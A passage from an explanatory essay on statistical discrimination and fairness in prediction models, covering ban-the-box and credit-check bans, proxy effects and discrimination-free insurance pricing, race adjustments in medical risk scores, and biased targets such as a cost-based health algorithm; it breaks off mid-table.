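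Economists often overlook mistaken beliefs of this kind. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) found in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that fewer than 7% of the empirical papers on discrimination they reviewed considered them. In their own experiments, giving evaluators accurate information reduced the discrimination that came from false beliefs. So telling employers the true conviction rates might undo some of the damage without bringing back the box, but it wouldn't remove the part of the gap that accurate averages produce.

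A different process may also have contributed. Some employers might reject a borderline applicant for having either a record or a Black-sounding name. Hiding records would then help white applicants with convictions but not Black ones, whom these employers would still reject because of their names. Agan and Starr think both processes probably contributed, but their sample was too small to separate the two effects.

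### Who gained from the bans

The overall effect on Black men depends on how many of them have records. *Ban The Box?*, a theoretical paper from 2022, quotes the economist Steven Raphael's list of what matters: how much people with records gain, how much people without them lose, and the relative size of the two classes within the group. In the raw callback figures, Black applicants with records gained 2.6 points and those without lost 1.7. About half of the fictitious applicants had records, so the average rose slightly. If only a quarter had records, it would have fallen by 0.6 points. (Allowing for the trend at unaffected employers makes the picture worse, with Black callbacks down about 2 points and white callbacks up about 2.)

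Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, studied employment rather than callbacks, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey, from 2004 to 2014. They compared employment before and after places adopted a ban-the-box law, using places without one as a comparison. Young Black men without college degrees became 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job. The fall was 2.3 points for similar Hispanic men, though that estimate is less certain. Older Black men with little education became more likely to work, which fits employers trying to avoid recent offenders better than it fits simple dislike of Black workers. The harm was also greater when unemployment was high and employers could more easily turn away whole categories of applicants.

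Later work suggests this result is fragile. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) corrected mistakes in the record of which places had ban-the-box laws and when. The estimates from the Current Population Survey barely changed. But in the much larger American Community Survey, the effect on employment was not significant after the correction, and the two surveys' results differed by more than chance would explain. Burton and Wasser found no evidence that the make-up of the samples or the survey weights caused the disagreement.

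Doleac and Hansen preferred the smaller survey because the larger one changed its employment question in 2008. That is a fair reason for caution about comparisons across that year, but the larger survey is more likely to detect an effect of the size they reported, so its null result is hard to dismiss.

Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They reproduced the fall of about 3 percentage points in young Black men's employment up to 2014, but found a small, statistically insignificant rise from 2014 to 2019. They also traced the earlier fall to laws that covered only state government jobs, which appeared to cut employment in this group by about 10 points. They find so large an effect implausible because few people work in such jobs, and they suspect that the original result was a fluke. They acknowledge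 that the results may instead differ because employers couldn't be so choosy in the tighter labour market after 2014, and warn that their own data could miss modest effects.

The evidence that the laws helped people with records is also thin. Rose (2021), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, linked earnings to court records for about 300,000 people in Washington State. Quarterly earnings were about 30% lower three years after a first conviction than three years before it. Seattle's 2013 law covered private employers and the city actively enforced it, but it had a negligible effect on the earnings and employment of people with convictions. Rose suggests that employers ran their checks later and rejected the same people, or that people with records were already applying to firms that accepted applicants with records. If the second explanation is right, an experiment that sends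 applicants with records to every kind of employer overstates how much the box hurt them.

Other studies disagree. Kaestner and Wang report that Craigie found the laws raised by 4 percentage points the chance that young adults with convictions held a public-sector job, and that Jackson and Zhao found a Massachusetts law reduced employment among people with records. Of the seven employment studies Kaestner and Wang count, including their own, two found gains, three found no effect and two found harm. *Do Ban-the-Box Policies Increase the Hiring of Applicants with Criminal Records?* (Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found that people with records were no more likely to pass the final background check after two such policies took effect.

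In the newest study, *Testing Common Causality of Covariates*, Karim (2026) finds that statewide laws for private employers raised wages among private-sector workers aged 18 to 34 but slightly reduced private-sector employment. There was little sign that the effects were concentrated in any racial or ethnic group. Karim's survey data don't record convictions, so they can't show whether the higher wages went to the people the laws were meant to help.

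White men with records benefited most clearly in the callback experiment, but nobody has shown convincingly that they or anyone else gained many jobs. Evidence from before the bans is also mixed. The 2016 paper by Agan and Starr cites Finlay's work on states that put criminal records online. Black men without records did better when employers could look up records, as Strahilevitz's argument for open records predicts, but young Black men as a whole appeared to do worse.

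### Credit checks on job applicants

Employers in the United States also use credit reports to screen applicants, and several states have banned the practice. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that these bans hurt Black workers, even though Black Americans have lower credit scores on average. The bans reduced the rate at which Black job-seekers found work by 3 percentage points and raised the rate at which newly hired Black workers involuntarily lost their jobs by 4 points.

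Their explanation is that a ban hurts the people for whom the lost signal was most precise compared with the remaining signals. They estimate that the standard deviation of the random error in other screening tools, such as interviews, is about 60% higher for Black job-seekers than for white ones.

The signal model shows how much this can matter even if the groups are equally good. Suppose quality averages 50 in both groups, with a variance of 100, and an employer hires anyone it rates above 60. The interview has an error variance of 100 for white applicants and 256 for Black applicants, whose error standard deviation is 60% higher. The credit report has an error variance of 100 for both groups.

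| Share hired | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Interview and credit report | 11.0% | 9.5% |
| Interview only | 7.9% | 3.0% |

An employer that trusts an interview less gives more weight to the group average, and here the average applicant doesn't get the job. Losing the credit report therefore reduces Black applicants' chance of getting the job by about twice as many percentage points as it does white applicants' chance.

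Lower average credit scores don't necessarily change this. If every Black applicant's credit score were 10 points lower for reasons unrelated to their work, an employer that knew this would add the 10 points back, but it would have to take race into account to do so. An employer that reads every report the same way would penalize Black applicants for their lower scores, so a ban could help them. Bartik and Nelson's theory therefore fits best where employers already adjust for race, consciously or not.

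People with money problems seem to have benefited from the same bans. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, followed unemployed people in a government survey that asked whether they had recently failed to meet essential expenses. Among those who had, bans raised the job-finding rate by about 28%, which shortens a typical spell of unemployment by roughly seven weeks. Their new jobs also lasted longer. The improvement began only after the bans took effect, and only among people looking for the kinds of job the bans covered, which makes coincidence less likely.

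These results are compatible with Bartik and Nelson's because having poor credit and being Black overlap but are not the same. A ban can help a Black applicant with unpaid bills and harm one with a clean credit report whose interview the employer doesn't trust. Friedberg and colleagues had too few Black job-seekers in the states with bans to test this. They found no significant change for people without money problems, but a small loss spread across this larger group could cancel out the gains. By their figures, about 28% of unemployment spells involved financial distress, so if both groups otherwise found work equally fast, a fall of about 11% in the rate at which the rest found work would be enough.

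The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston's summary of *"No More Credit Score"* reports a similar split between places. Employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, while job advertisements began to ask for more education and experience. Overall, the study found relatively worse outcomes for Black workers, people under 22 and people with middling-to-low scores. Employers had replaced the banned credit information with requirements that these groups were less able to meet.

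Credit reports may not matter this much in hiring. US credit bureaus delete bankruptcies after a fixed number of years, and *Bad Credit, No Problem?* compares people before and after the deletion. Their credit scores and borrowing rose substantially, but the effect on employment and earnings was precisely estimated at zero. A ban hides missed payments and court judgments as well as bankruptcies, which may be why Friedberg and colleagues found a larger effect.

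### Thin credit files

Lenders depend on credit records far more than employers do, but some borrowers have *thin files*, with few past loans or payments for a score to draw on. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that a widely used American credit score was a noisier predictor of default for groups that lenders have traditionally underserved. The main cause was the underlying data, because people in these groups more often have thin files.

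Blattner and Nelson conclude that more advanced prediction technology won't remove the noise in credit scores based on thin files. A lender with a thin file has already used the information in it, whereas Kleinberg and Mullainathan's college could gain accuracy from a more complex rule because it had essays it had chosen not to read. The obvious remedy for the lender is to collect new information, such as records of rent payments. Using a model of the US mortgage market, Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the disparities in approval rates, and in how often credit goes to the wrong people, by about half.

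Credit data could be unusually noisy for disadvantaged borrowers and still be the signal whose loss would hurt Black job-seekers most. A lender compares a thin credit file with a thick one, but an employer compares it with an interview, which may be less reliable than the file.

### When a new signal helps

New information about individuals helps a group most when decision-makers had expected little of its members. Doleac and Hansen describe a study by Wozniak, which found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers began testing workers for drugs, though many people had expected testing to hurt Black applicants. Low-skilled Black men gained the most, apparently because the tests let them disprove employers' assumptions about drug use. Autor and Scarborough studied a national company that introduced personality tests, on which minority applicants scored lower on average. The company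 hired more productive workers, and the racial mix of its staff didn't change. Lower scores reduce a group's chances only if they are worse than the employer already expected.

The effect of better information also depends on the hiring cutoff. In the original example, with group means of 60 and 50, an employer that hires everyone rated above 65 hires 1.7% of group B with one test and 3.3% with two. If the number of jobs is fixed, group B's share of them rises from about 7% to 10%. But if the employer hires everyone rated above 45, the second test cuts group B's hiring rate from 76% to 73%. Better information spreads people's ratings further from their group's average, which helps a group whose average is below the cutoff and hurts one whose average is above it. A precise new signal therefore helps outsiders applying for scarce jobs more than it helps people applying for something most of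 them already receive.

If the decision-maker ignores group membership, a new signal makes decisions fairer only if it is less biased than the signals already in use. Suppose the two groups are equally good, but the existing test scores everyone in group B 10 points too low. With the same variances as before, a linear formula that ignores group rates group B 4.4 points lower on average. Adding an equally noisy but unbiased test reduces this gap to 2.9 points, because some of the weight shifts from the biased test to the fair one. Adding a second test with the same 10-point bias would instead widen the gap to 5.7 points.

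## Leaving out the protected attribute and what the other variables then carry

In the signal model, an employer that ignored group gave a single test score slightly more weight than one that used group (0.56 instead of 0.5). High scorers more often came from the group with the higher average, so the score was also a weak sign of group, even though the test was no more reliable. This is omitted-variable bias caused by leaving out the protected attribute. Because the error is in the decision model rather than in an audit, it changes how people are treated.

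### A price that still depends on group

Suppose the monthly cost of insuring a driver, in dollars, is

cost = 2x + 10g.

Here x is how far the person drives in a year, in thousands of miles, and g is the person's group, 0 or 1. The two groups are the same size. Group 0 averages 10,000 miles and group 1 averages 14,000, and x has a variance of 16 within each group.

An insurer that leaves out group fits a straight line to mileage alone. The omitted-variable formula gives its slope:

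slope = 2 + 10 × (rise in group 1's share of drivers per unit of x).

The covariance of x and g is 4 × ½ × ½ = 1. The variance of x among all drivers is 20, with 16 from variation within the groups and 4 from the difference between their averages. Group 1's share therefore rises by 1/20, or 5 percentage points, with every thousand miles. When g is left out, the slope on mileage is 2 + 10 × 0.05 = 2.5, which is 0.5 higher because mileage is acting as a proxy for group.

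Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give a general formula for a price that ignores group, which they call the unawareness price. At each value of x, it equals

When the protected attribute is left out, the expected cost for people with a given x is (expected cost in group 0 at that x × group 0's share of people with that x) + (expected cost in group 1 at that x × group 1's share of people with that x).

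At 18,000 miles, the expected cost is $36 in group 0 and $46 in group 1, and group 1 makes up 80% of drivers according to the straight line. The price is therefore 0.2 × 36 + 0.8 × 46 = $44. A member of group 0 who drives that far pays $8 too much, because most people who drive that far belong to group 1. A member of group 1 who drives 6,000 miles has an expected cost of $22 but pays $14.

Leaving group membership out of the model helps group 1 on average, since its members pay $34 but cost $38. The proxy effect works against drivers in either group whose mileage is typical of group 1.

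### Four remedies

The table compares four things the insurer could do. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between price and cost.

| Remedy | Price | Average price, group 0 | Average price, group 1 | Raw gap | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop mileage | 29 | $29 | $29 | $0 | $12.0 |
| Leave the model blind | 2.5x − 1 | $24 | $34 | $10 | $4.5 |
| Use group openly | 2x + 10g | $20 | $38 | $18 | $0 |
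| Fit with group, then average over it | 2x + 5 | $25 | $33 | $8 | $5.0 |

Dropping mileage closes the gap, but someone who hardly drives then pays as much as someone who drives all day. With several variables, dropping one can even increase discrimination. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) simulates a model with three yes/no features, two of which together reveal a person's group. Removing one of those two and retraining raised the paper's measure of discrimination from 14.0% to 24.8%.

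Using group openly gives perfectly accurate prices here. It also puts a direct weight of $10 on group, which the law often forbids.

The fourth remedy takes three steps:

1. Fit the model with group included, which gives 2x + 10g.
2. Calculate two prices for each driver, one as if they belonged to group 0 (2x) and one as if they belonged to group 1 (2x + 10).
3. Average the two prices with the same weights for everyone, which gives 2x + 5.

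Pope and Sydnor proposed this method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011) and illustrated it with data from an American system that directs unemployed people to job-search help. They say it removes proxy effects and keeps more accuracy than a ban on contentious variables such as zip codes. In the insurance example, the method's typical error is $5, compared with $12 when the insurer drops mileage. It is slightly less accurate than the blind price, which is the most accurate straight line that doesn't use group, so removing the proxy effect necessarily reduces accuracy.

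Insurance researchers call the averaged price "discrimination-free". According to *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), the calculation combines an estimate of expected costs that uses the protected attribute with a set of weights for the groups. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) explains that the weights are usually each group's share of all customers, though an insurer could use other weights it can justify socially. The blind price differs only in that its weights change with x. The two prices are the same if knowing the group doesn't improve the insurer's cost estimate once it knows x, or if x is unrelated to group.

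The insurer needs to know its customers' groups when it fits the model, but not when it quotes a price. A company that has never recorded race must therefore collect or estimate that data before it can use the method.

*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes another premium, calculated with reweighted probabilities so that the price is no longer sensitive to the protected attribute. In its example, where men cost more to insure than women, the new premium rises with a customer's riskiness until it exceeds even the best estimate for men. It therefore penalises risky behaviour more heavily than the averaged price does.

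### What averaging leaves in place

Under the averaged price, group 1 still pays $8 more, because its members drive 4,000 more miles and each thousand miles adds $2. Suppose they drive further because housing discrimination kept them away from the places with jobs. The averaged price then passes the full cost of that discrimination on to them. In causal graph terms, averaging over group treats mileage as a resolving variable.

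Lindholm and colleagues defend prices that leave such differences in place. They imagine two insurers whose customers' claims depend only on a permitted covariate. The covariate has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute at one company and no correlation at the other. A rule that prices must be unrelated to group would let only the second company use the covariate, although it predicts claims equally well at both. This is a good objection to imposing the rule on each insurer separately. It leaves open whether the difference in the covariate is just, and Lindholm and colleagues take the list of permitted covariates as given by law or social norms.

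Averaging over group also does not stop a decision-maker from discriminating through another variable. The lender that decided by area already ignored group, so averaging would not change its rule.

Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, tested both situations on about 2.1 million American mortgage applications from 2018, after changing some of the lenders' decisions. In the first test, he randomly turned approvals of Hispanic applicants into denials until their denial rate had roughly doubled. He then trained models on the altered decisions and checked how well they recovered the real ones. The last column gives the chance that a model ranks a random applicant whom lenders really approved above a random applicant whom they really denied.

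| | Denied, Hispanic | Denied, others | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% | |
| Altered decisions | 19.3% | 6.2% | |
| Model without ethnicity | 17.3% | 6.4% | 78% |
| Average over ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% | 79% |
| Most favourable prediction for either group | 13.6% | 6.7% | 79% |
| Penalty for association with ethnicity | 10.9% | 6.9% | 70% |

The model without ethnicity reproduced more than three-quarters of the added gap, using variables such as credit score, income, property type and county. Averaging left about a third of the added gap. Part of that third comes from Tenev's cut-off, which made every model deny about 7.2% of applicants. That matches the altered data, but lenders had really denied 6.5%. The penalty method came closest to the real denial rates but was the worst at identifying which applicants lenders had really denied.

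In the second test, Tenev denied applicants from the neighbourhoods with the largest Hispanic shares. Taking the more favourable of the two ethnic predictions now left two-thirds of the false denials of Hispanic applicants in place, because everyone in those neighbourhoods had been affected. Averaging worked much better, but only because Tenev averaged over county as well as ethnicity. Averaging over county discards whatever county legitimately predicts, and a modeller would first have to suspect county.

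Averaging can also be inaccurate for small groups when a covariate relates differently to the outcome for them. Suppose each unit of a covariate adds $2 to the cost of insuring members of the majority and nothing for a minority that makes up 5% of customers. The averaged price charges everyone $1.90 per unit, almost the same as the majority's $2. Tenev's data contain a real difference of this kind. Lenders denied Hispanic applicants more often overall, but among applicants whose debt payments exceeded 80% of their income, they denied 75% of Hispanic applicants and 80% of others.

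### Predicting college grades with and without race

If a variable predicts differently in different groups, a model needs group membership as an input to use that variable properly. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a firm that predicts sales from past sales and managers' ratings. The managers rate men informatively but give every woman the lowest score. Without sex as an input, the model has to interpret the ratings the same way for everyone, so it underestimates women's sales. If sex is included, the model can learn to disregard the ratings for women.

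Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue more generally that a preference for fairness should change only how people use a prediction, not the prediction itself. Suppose a college has decided how many places to give each racial group. It will still want the strongest applicants within each group, so it needs the most accurate ranking it can get, and using race may improve that ranking. The college can then act on its views about fairness by setting a different cut-off for each group.

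They tested this with a US government survey that followed a nationally representative sample of eighth graders from 1988 until 2000, when they were in their mid-twenties. The analysis covers the 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. They used high-school information, including achievement tests in four subjects, to predict who would have a college grade average below 2.75, and then simulated admissions with three predictors. One ignored race, another adjusted the high-school data so that Black and white students had the same averages, and the third used race.

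The table shows the share of admitted students who would be Black if the college let 14% of its students have low grades.

| Predictor | Black share of admitted students |
|---|---|
| Ignores race | 7% |
| Equalises average high-school results | 11% |
| Uses race | 19% |

Black students made up about 10% of the sample. The first predictor leaves them underrepresented, while the third gives them nearly double their share, with the same proportion of low grades in the class. The predictors differ because test scores and other high-school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. The race-blind model placed some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth of applicants, while the race-aware model placed the same students in the safest tenth. With only 469 Black students, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 7% and 19% is large.

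With only one covariate, adding a constant for race wouldn't have produced this result. In the insurance example, 2.5x − 1, 2x + 5 and 2x + 10g all rank the members of each group in the same order, so an insurer that sets a separate cut-off for each group could use any of them. Knowing group improves the ranking within a group if the slopes differ, or if there are several covariates and the blind model gives too much weight to those most closely related to group.

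The simulated college also set a separate cut-off for each race, even when its predictor ignored race. A college that had to use one cut-off for everyone might get the opposite result. In the example about admissions essays, the college that used group to predict graduation but didn't read essays admitted nobody from group B.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, acknowledge that the argument is limited by its assumptions. Many decisions have no precisely defined outcome to predict. The organisation that builds the model may also not share society's goals, and may even want to discriminate. They describe a model in which a regulator can only ban firms from using certain characteristics. If firms must fully disclose their training data and procedure, the best policy is to let them use anything that predicts the outcome. So the economic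 case for using race in predictions is much stronger where someone can check how firms use it.

### Race in medical risk scores

In medicine, underestimating someone's risk can mean they miss a test they need. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing equitable algorithms*, studied this with data on about 18,000 American adults from a national health survey. They predicted diabetes from age and body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height), with and without race and ethnicity. Following earlier research, they assumed that screening benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%.

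The blind model gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a diabetes risk of 1.15%, so it would not recommend screening. But close to 2% of Asian patients with that score had diabetes. The model gave a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, but the true figure was 1.3%. Overall, it would miss nearly 14% of Asian patients, who could expect to benefit from screening, and would screen about 9% of white patients unnecessarily. It also underestimated risk for Black and Hispanic patients.

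Averaging over race wouldn't fix this, because it would still give the same score to an Asian patient and a white patient of the same age and BMI. The method suits a decision-maker who thinks group differences should not affect the result, but a patient deciding whether to have a blood test wants the result to include them.

Race can also help when doctors record a covariate less accurately for one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examined family history of colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of whom were Black. Over ten years, 1.5% of Black participants and 1.3% of white participants developed the cancer, but 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of white participants. Black participants were also more likely to say they didn't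 know their family history.

A reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74 for white participants but made no detectable difference for Black participants (odds ratio 0.98). A model without race applied a single odds ratio of 1.26 to everyone. Zink and colleagues then built a second model that included race and let the effect of family history differ by race. With this model, the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

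The researchers consider underreporting of family history an important cause of these results, but it can't be the whole explanation. If one in ten Black participants who reported no family history really had one, an odds ratio of 1.74 would fall only to about 1.6, because those who did report a history would still be at higher risk. Some of those reports may have been mistaken, or the difference may partly be chance, since the estimate for Black participants is compatible with values from 0.72 to 1.29.

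The change in who counts as high-risk must also come mostly from the general term for race, because few people reported a family history. Among those who reported none, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer, which Zink and colleagues attribute to factors including access to care and the environment. The second model was better calibrated for both groups but only slightly better at ranking people by risk.

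Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) similarly found, in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, that including race and ethnicity made predictions of recurrence more accurate for minority patients. They studied 4,230 patients who had undergone surgery for colorectal cancer.

### The case against race adjustment

Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, argues that race adjustments in many diagnostic algorithms make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms. Starr also objects on principle to treating individuals according to statistical generalisations about their groups. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected such generalisations as a justification for discrimination.

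Zink and colleagues accept that some existing adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs, and that doctors have mistaken the effects of social conditions for biological differences. An adjustment can also do harm if the model overfits a small group or predicts a biased outcome. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues likewise see guarding against biological determinism as a possible reason to leave race out, but they argue that doing so leads to worse decisions for patients of every race.

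In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani use a formal model to defend adjusting for race. They find that, if the aim is to maximise patients' health, patients of all races do better when doctors use race alongside other information, even if the records measure race imperfectly. On this view, doctors should use any covariate that changes the probability of illness, and race has no special status. The conclusion still holds when they add to the model an earlier period in which society can act on the underlying causes of disease.

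That result applies to decisions based on correct probabilities, so it doesn't justify an adjustment estimated from bad data. It also leaves out any harm from teaching doctors to think of race as a biological cause.

The objection about access depends on which way an adjustment moves the score. The adjustments Starr criticises keep Black patients from care, while those for diabetes and colorectal cancer would bring more Black patients in for screening. The objection on principle applies to both kinds of adjustment, since the diabetes score makes it harder for a white patient to get screened than for an Asian patient of the same age and BMI. Someone who rejects every generalisation based on race has to accept that a score that ignores race will miss some Asian patients who need the test.

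Better records, such as accurate family histories, could reduce doctors' need to use race. But the difference Zink and colleagues found persisted after they added education, income and health insurance to the model, so the missing information may be hard to identify.

### Measuring how strongly a feature can stand in for group

Companies that can't use the protected attribute often screen their other variables for proxies. They usually look for variables that correlate highly with group membership, but this can miss a variable that reveals group membership only for some people.

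Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that looks for a feature's most revealing value. Sharma works for Upstart, a company in the lending industry, where the law makes this a practical problem. The test divides the feature into ranges, calculates the share of people in each range who belong to the group, and flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold T:

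T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the people in the data. B is the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times as common that range of values must be among members of the group as among other people. For a group that makes up 20% of the data, a Bayes factor of 19 gives a threshold of 82.6%. A fixed threshold of 95% would treat groups unequally, because it would require a Bayes factor of 4.75 for a group with an 80% share and about 614 for a group with a 3% share.

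Sharma tested this on simulated features, including one in which members of a group were concentrated in a narrow range of values. At the strongest setting, 91% of people in the most revealing range belonged to the group, but the correlation between the feature and group was only 0.02. In a well-known US census dataset, a common measure of overall association with being Asian or Pacific Islander was higher for birth in the United States than for birth in China, India or Vietnam. The test flagged those three countries instead.

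Companies typically remove a feature that they identify as a proxy for a protected attribute. Sharma suggests instead adjusting the feature with a correction learned from the model's other features, so that no single range of its values reveals too much about the protected attribute. In data on Californians' incomes, low education was a sign of being in the census category "some other race". With one type of model, three levels of adjustment weakened this link and kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that removing education would have lost.

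How well a feature reveals group membership is different from its proxy effect in a particular model. In the insurance example, the correlation between mileage and group is about 0.45 regardless of what determines costs. The drivers are the same throughout the table, and only the costs change.

| | Only mileage affects cost | Both affect cost | Only group affects cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2x | 2x + 10g | 10g |
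| Slope on mileage in the blind model | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Part of the slope that stands in for group | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the same correlation, the proxy effect can make up none, a fifth or all of the slope. Sharma's test doesn't use costs, so it gives the same result in all three cases. About 87% of drivers in the top tenth by mileage belong to group 1. If the groups are equal in size, a Bayes factor of 19 sets the threshold at 95%, so mileage passes even when all of its predictive power comes from group. A Bayes factor of 3 lowers the threshold to 75%, so mileage fails even when group has no effect on costs.

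Definitions that consider the model or the outcome disagree too. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) counts part of a model as a proxy if it is associated with the protected attribute and influences the model's output. Mileage could meet that definition in every column of the table. Sharma reports that the US Federal Reserve's definition requires a proxy to predict the outcome only through its association with group. Mileage meets that definition only in the last column. Neither definition distinguishes the middle case, where mileage has a legitimate use but the blind model gives it too much weight. To detect that case, an analyst has to fit the model with and without group and compare the slopes.

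Sharma argues for leaving the outcome out of the test so that a company can apply one standard to a feature across many models. That makes sense for deciding which features deserve a closer look. But the company still has to decide what to do about a feature such as a credit score, which lenders have agreed to accept even though it differs between groups. The test also examines one feature at a time, so it can miss features that reveal a person's group only in combination.

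## The target: what the model predicts and who counts as equally qualified

The remedies for proxies change how a model uses its inputs, but they don't change its *target*, the recorded outcome it learns to predict, such as insurance claims or college grades. If the records understate what one group needs or can do, better covariates help the model predict those understated values more accurately.

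Suppose a hospital treats two equally large groups of patients who are equally ill. It spends $10,000 a year on each patient in group A and $8,000 on each patient in group B, because people in group B find it harder to get appointments. The hospital wants to give extra nursing to the patients who need it most, and it uses predicted spending to find them. A crude model predicts $9,000 for everyone. Every prediction is wrong by $1,000, but equally ill patients get the same priority for extra nursing.

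The hospital then adds each patient's clinic to the model. Group A uses one clinic and group B uses another, so the model now predicts $10,000 for group A and $8,000 for group B, and its error falls to zero. The model still puts no direct weight on group, but its predictions now differ by $2,000 between groups for patients with equal need. If the hospital has enough nurses for half the patients, the nurses all go to group A.

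Other covariates can help. Suppose the number of illnesses per patient has the same distribution in both groups, and the hospital spends $2,000 per illness in group A and $1,600 in group B. A model that uses only the number of illnesses predicts $1,800 per illness, so it ranks the sickest patients in both groups first. Adding the clinic brings back the gap between predictions for equally sick patients in the two groups. Both covariates improve predictions of spending, so the hospital can't tell from accuracy which one helps the sickest patients.

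### More information and worse predictions

When the target is biased, extra information can also make a model worse at predicting the true outcome, which is what the decision-maker cares about. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives a test for when to leave a covariate out. The analyst compares people who are alike on the model's other covariates and checks how the new one is related to the recorded target and to the true outcome. If the two relationships run in opposite directions, or the covariate is unrelated to the true outcome, a model without it predicts the true outcome better. The proof assumes that the covariate has a linear effect on the predictions. Under this test, the clinic should be left out because it predicts spending but not illness.

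Their main example is a model that courts use to judge how likely someone is to commit a crime. Its target is usually arrests, which depend on where the police are as well as on what people do. Suppose that in each of two areas, half the people have a 60% chance of offending in any year and the other half have a 20% chance. Police arrest half the offenders in the heavily policed area and a quarter of those in the other.

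| Last year's record | Policing | Chance of offending this year | Chance of arrest this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | Heavy | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| No arrest | Light | 38.9% | 9.7% |
| Arrest | Heavy | 50% | 25% |
| Arrest | Light | 50% | 12.5% |

A model that predicts arrests from area and arrest record (the two columns on the left) gives a person in the heavily policed area with no arrest a higher score than a person in the other area with one (18.8% against 12.5%), although the second person is more likely to offend. A model that ignores area ranks the two correctly. A clean record is slightly better evidence of good behaviour where police are watching closely, but the model that uses area still raises the scores of people who live there.

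Nobody records undetected crimes, so an analyst can calculate how area is related to arrests but has to assume how it is related to offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county but still had to simulate the true offences under a range of assumptions. They also prove that the usual advice to include all available information is sound when the errors in the target are purely random.

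### The health-risk algorithm

American health systems use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra appointments and dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used insurance claims from the previous year, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

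The study covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The table shows yearly averages.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses, but their care cost only 12% more. Even patients whose care cost the same could have different needs. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that more of the money for Black patients went to care such as emergency visits for complications of diabetes.

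The hospital automatically enrolled patients in the top 3% of scores for extra help. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm put no direct weight on race, and Black patients' average score was higher, so an auditor who looked only at the raw gap would have thought it slightly favoured them.

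Diagnosed illnesses are an imperfect measure of need too. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, in which case the true gap is larger. At the same score, Black patients also showed more signs of uncontrolled illness in laboratory tests and other measurements, which depend less on a doctor's diagnosis.

The researchers then trained new models with different targets. When they used total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black, compared with 26.7% when they used the number of active chronic illnesses. They also worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced Black patients' excess illness at equal scores by 84%. Neither change required new information about the patients.

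The cost predictions were accurate for both groups, and an insurer would want them for setting next year's budget. They were biased only when used to decide who needed a nurse, so testing a model against the target it was trained to predict won't reveal this kind of bias.

Other researchers have since used the same data to look for ways of catching such mistakes earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used a tool called AEquity to compare three possible targets (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic illnesses). The tool could identify the least biased target from the records of only 1,024 patients. That could save a hospital from deploying the wrong model, but only if someone has already recorded a better target.

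### Who counts as equally qualified

An auditor who compared patients with the same costs would have found little wrong with the health algorithm, while one who compared equally ill patients would have found a large disparity. Bohren and colleagues argue that researchers choose whom to compare in every study of discrimination, usually without stating the choice. That choice determines the amount of total discrimination, which researchers can then divide into direct and systemic parts.

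In one version of Bohren and colleagues' cancer-screening example, the nurse gives Black patients lower risk scores than white patients with the same history. The doctor offers screening to white patients with a medium or high score, but to Black patients only if their score is high. Suppose the nurse's scores are as follows.

| Nurse's score | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
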